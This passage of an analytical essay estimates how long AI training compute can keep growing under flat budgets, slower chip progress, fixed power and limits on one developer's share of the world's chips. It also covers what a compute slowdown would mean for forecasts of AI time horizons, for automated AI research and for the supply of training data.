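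A more important correction was that budgets probably wouldn't stay flat for two decades. Nesov compared the largest projects of the dot-com boom, which cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, with the roughly $80 billion a year that large cloud companies could afford 25 years later. If AI companies' budgets also triple after the late 2020s, and a developer puts two years of spending into one system, a 2050 system could cost $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure. The second 2,000-fold rise would then come about five years earlier, in 2045. Spending would grow by a factor of 1.1 a year and compute by about 1.55, the same as the supply-side estimate. Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s and a recovery from a lower level, not steady growth.

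The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sides chose round numbers for trends two decades ahead. The $80 billion figure is also out of date, since Amazon alone expects to invest $220 billion in 2026. A higher ceiling on spending would delay the slowdown but wouldn't change the rate of growth afterwards.

### If chip progress slows too

Another commenter objected that 1.4 times a year might be too optimistic, because chip progress depends on rising research spending and could slow to almost nothing if chip sales stopped growing. Nesov answered that chip research takes years to pay off, so spending in the 2020s might support progress well into the 2030s. Nesov accepted that the slowdown would be worse than projected if price-performance stalled.

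The evidence on research productivity suggests a gradual decline. The 18-fold rise in the number of chip researchers took about four decades, which is roughly 7% a year. Suppose price-performance also needs that much extra research to keep its pace and the number of researchers stops growing in 2028. A simple model of diminishing returns then gives

growth rate after *t* years = initial growth rate ÷ (1 + 0.07*t*)

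with growth measured in logarithms. Progress would take about 14 years to fall to half its initial rate, and the second 2,000-fold rise would take about 55 years instead of 22.6. This probably overstates the problem, because AI companies are not the only customers who pay for chip research.

The table shows how much the date depends on the growth rate:

| Growth per year | What it assumes | Years to repeat 2,000× | Reached in about |
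|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | Better chips only, at the commenter's long-run rate | 41.7 | 2070 |
| 1.4× | Flat budgets and Nesov's price-performance | 22.6 | 2051 |
| 1.49× | Flat budgets and price-performance as measured since 2023 | 19.1 | 2047 |
| 1.55× | Slowly growing budgets or chip production | 17.3 | 2045 |

The same rise would take six years at the 2022 to 2026 growth rate. It would take much longer at any of the slower rates, so the argument doesn't depend on which of them is right.

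Growth wouldn't fall to these rates immediately, because developers can keep using old chips. Suppose a company's computing capacity has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, so that 60% of it is less than a year old. If the company then holds spending flat and retires no chips, while price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, its capacity grows by a factor of 1.84 in the first year, 1.64 in the second and 1.55 in the third. Retiring old chips would bring growth down faster.

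### If power stops growing

With a fixed supply of electricity, computing speed can grow only as fast as energy efficiency. This rate can be estimated for OpenAI from what it has published. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this powered the equivalent of 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s. Capacity per gigawatt therefore rose from 500,000 to about 900,000 H100-equivalents in two years, growing by a factor of 1.34 a year. Epoch AI worked out the number of chips from the power, so this growth rate mostly reflects the specifications of the chips it assumed OpenAI used.

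| Growth in computing per watt | Where the rate comes from | Years to repeat 2,000× | Reached in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 34.1 | 2062 |
| 1.34× | OpenAI's data centres, 2023 to 2025 | 26.0 | 2054 |
| 1.4× | Largest single sites since mid-2024 | 22.6 | 2051 |

Fixed power is thus about as restrictive as a fixed budget. But the dates in this table may be impossible to reach. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu put the limit on efficiency gains from conventional chips at a factor of 200. At 1.4 times a year, these chips will have improved by a factor of 5.4 by 2028, leaving a factor of about 37. A site with fixed power could then become at most about 37 times faster than it was in 2028, unless engineers had found a different kind of hardware.

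The same limit would eventually affect a developer with a fixed budget. Doing 2,000 times as much computing with chips that are 37 times as efficient takes 54 times the power. Electricity is now about 7% of a site's yearly cost, so at today's prices the power bill alone would be almost four times the original budget. Nesov's second 2,000-fold rise therefore needs either a higher limit or much cheaper electricity.

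### The limit on one developer's share

Growth can also slow while total spending and power are still rising, because the largest runs are growing faster than the industry that supplies them. Training compute for frontier language models grows 5 times a year, and the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5 times. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, although they aren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Rubin. Once runs stop getting longer, keeping to the trend means doubling the largest run's share of the world's chips every year:

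years until the limit = ln(largest possible share ÷ share today) ÷ ln(5 ÷ 2.5)

Chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will reach 50 million, and Colossus 2 will be 3% of it. The last column shows how much longer the trend could last if runs kept lengthening 1.4 times a year:

| Largest share one run could use | Years if runs stay the same length | Years if runs keep lengthening |
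|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 5.1 | 9.8 |

The 12% row is the most realistic for now, because at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips for all its work, including serving customers. A developer can put more of its own chips into one run only by cutting back on other work, including experiments and synthetic data generation, which Denain and Wu note come before the final run.

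Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips, as some are doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of working capacity at the end of 2025. Including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably still under half. These figures are rough, especially for Google and Meta, which use many of their chips for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers. OpenAI's capacity about quadrupled each year while the world's roughly tripled. Anthropic added capacity in 2026 by renting all of Colossus 1 from xAI, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, which did not increase the world's total.

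In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. They would hold 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the whole industry. For the industry to quadruple its capacity each year, it would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year at the recent rate of improvement in price-performance. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

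A company that already uses a quarter of the world's chip supply can't buy four times as many chips next year at anything like the same price, whatever its budget. Nesov didn't think one company's share of the supply was a meaningful number, because a developer's budget decides how many chips it can buy, but that is true only while the share is small.

### Compute slowdowns in forecasts of AI progress

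Some forecasters treat slower compute growth as an almost equal slowdown in AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predict the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, for tasks that AI completes half the time. Their argument has three steps:

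1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor, which measures how much better methods stretch each operation.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of the algorithmic factor is therefore proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.
3. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

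Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon. If growth in a developer's total compute slowed from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year, the time horizon's doubling time would rise from 7 months to about 26.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than on the old trend, because that milestone is further off and more of the progress towards it happens at the slower rate.

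Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within each family and test. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the result decisive. It supports the link between training compute and performance, but not the assumption that experiments alone determine how fast algorithms improve. Compute, research staff and algorithms all grew together from 2019 to 2025, so the historical trend can't show how much each contributed.

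The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, directly models AI's effect on research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. At that pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and research staff to delay that jump further, before counting any help from AI researchers.

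In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

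If they are right, budgets would level off in 2028 or 2029 too late to affect that milestone. The levelling off would matter much more if progress fell two or three years behind their forecast.

### What better algorithms and AI researchers could change

To compare these views, we can multiply training compute by the algorithmic factor and see how fast the product grows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5 times a year. With compute growing 3.55 times a year, the product grows 12.4 times. The table shows what happens when growth in compute falls to 1.4 times a year:

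| What happens to algorithms | Their growth per year | Growth of the product | Speed of progress (before the slowdown = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They slow in proportion to compute | 1.4× | 1.95× | 27% |
| They keep improving at the same rate | 3.5× | 4.9× | 63% |
| They improve 1.74 times as fast | 8.9× | 12.4× | 100% |

AI-run research could in principle produce the outcome in the last row. Speed here means the logarithm of yearly growth. If AI is speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold while compute grows as before, algorithms must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as they used to. If they kept improving at that rate after compute growth slowed, overall progress would still be about a third faster than before AI began to help. If algorithmic improvement instead slowed in proportion to compute growth, overall progress would fall to about 45% of that earlier speed, even with AI's help.

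The difference between these results depends on whether AI researchers need ever more chips for their experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has probably met its own definition of dramatic acceleration. That definition requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that growth in experimental compute probably drove some of the acceleration. That share of the acceleration would fade if compute growth slowed. Tadepalli also points out that success in AI research doesn't show that AI can master fields where data is harder to collect.

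One commenter on Nesov's post estimated that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its previous rate, because researchers would first learn to make better use of what they had. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter expected clearly slower progress only around 2031 or 2032.

Progress could also slow more than compute growth alone implies, because developers are running out of text. Nesov estimates that a mixture-of-experts model trains best on about 240 tokens for every parameter it uses per token. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need about 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets disclosed by early 2025 contained about 40 trillion. Experiments on smaller datasets suggest that developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, which would give them 200 trillion. To make full use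 of the compute, they would need synthetic data, video or methods that get more from each token.
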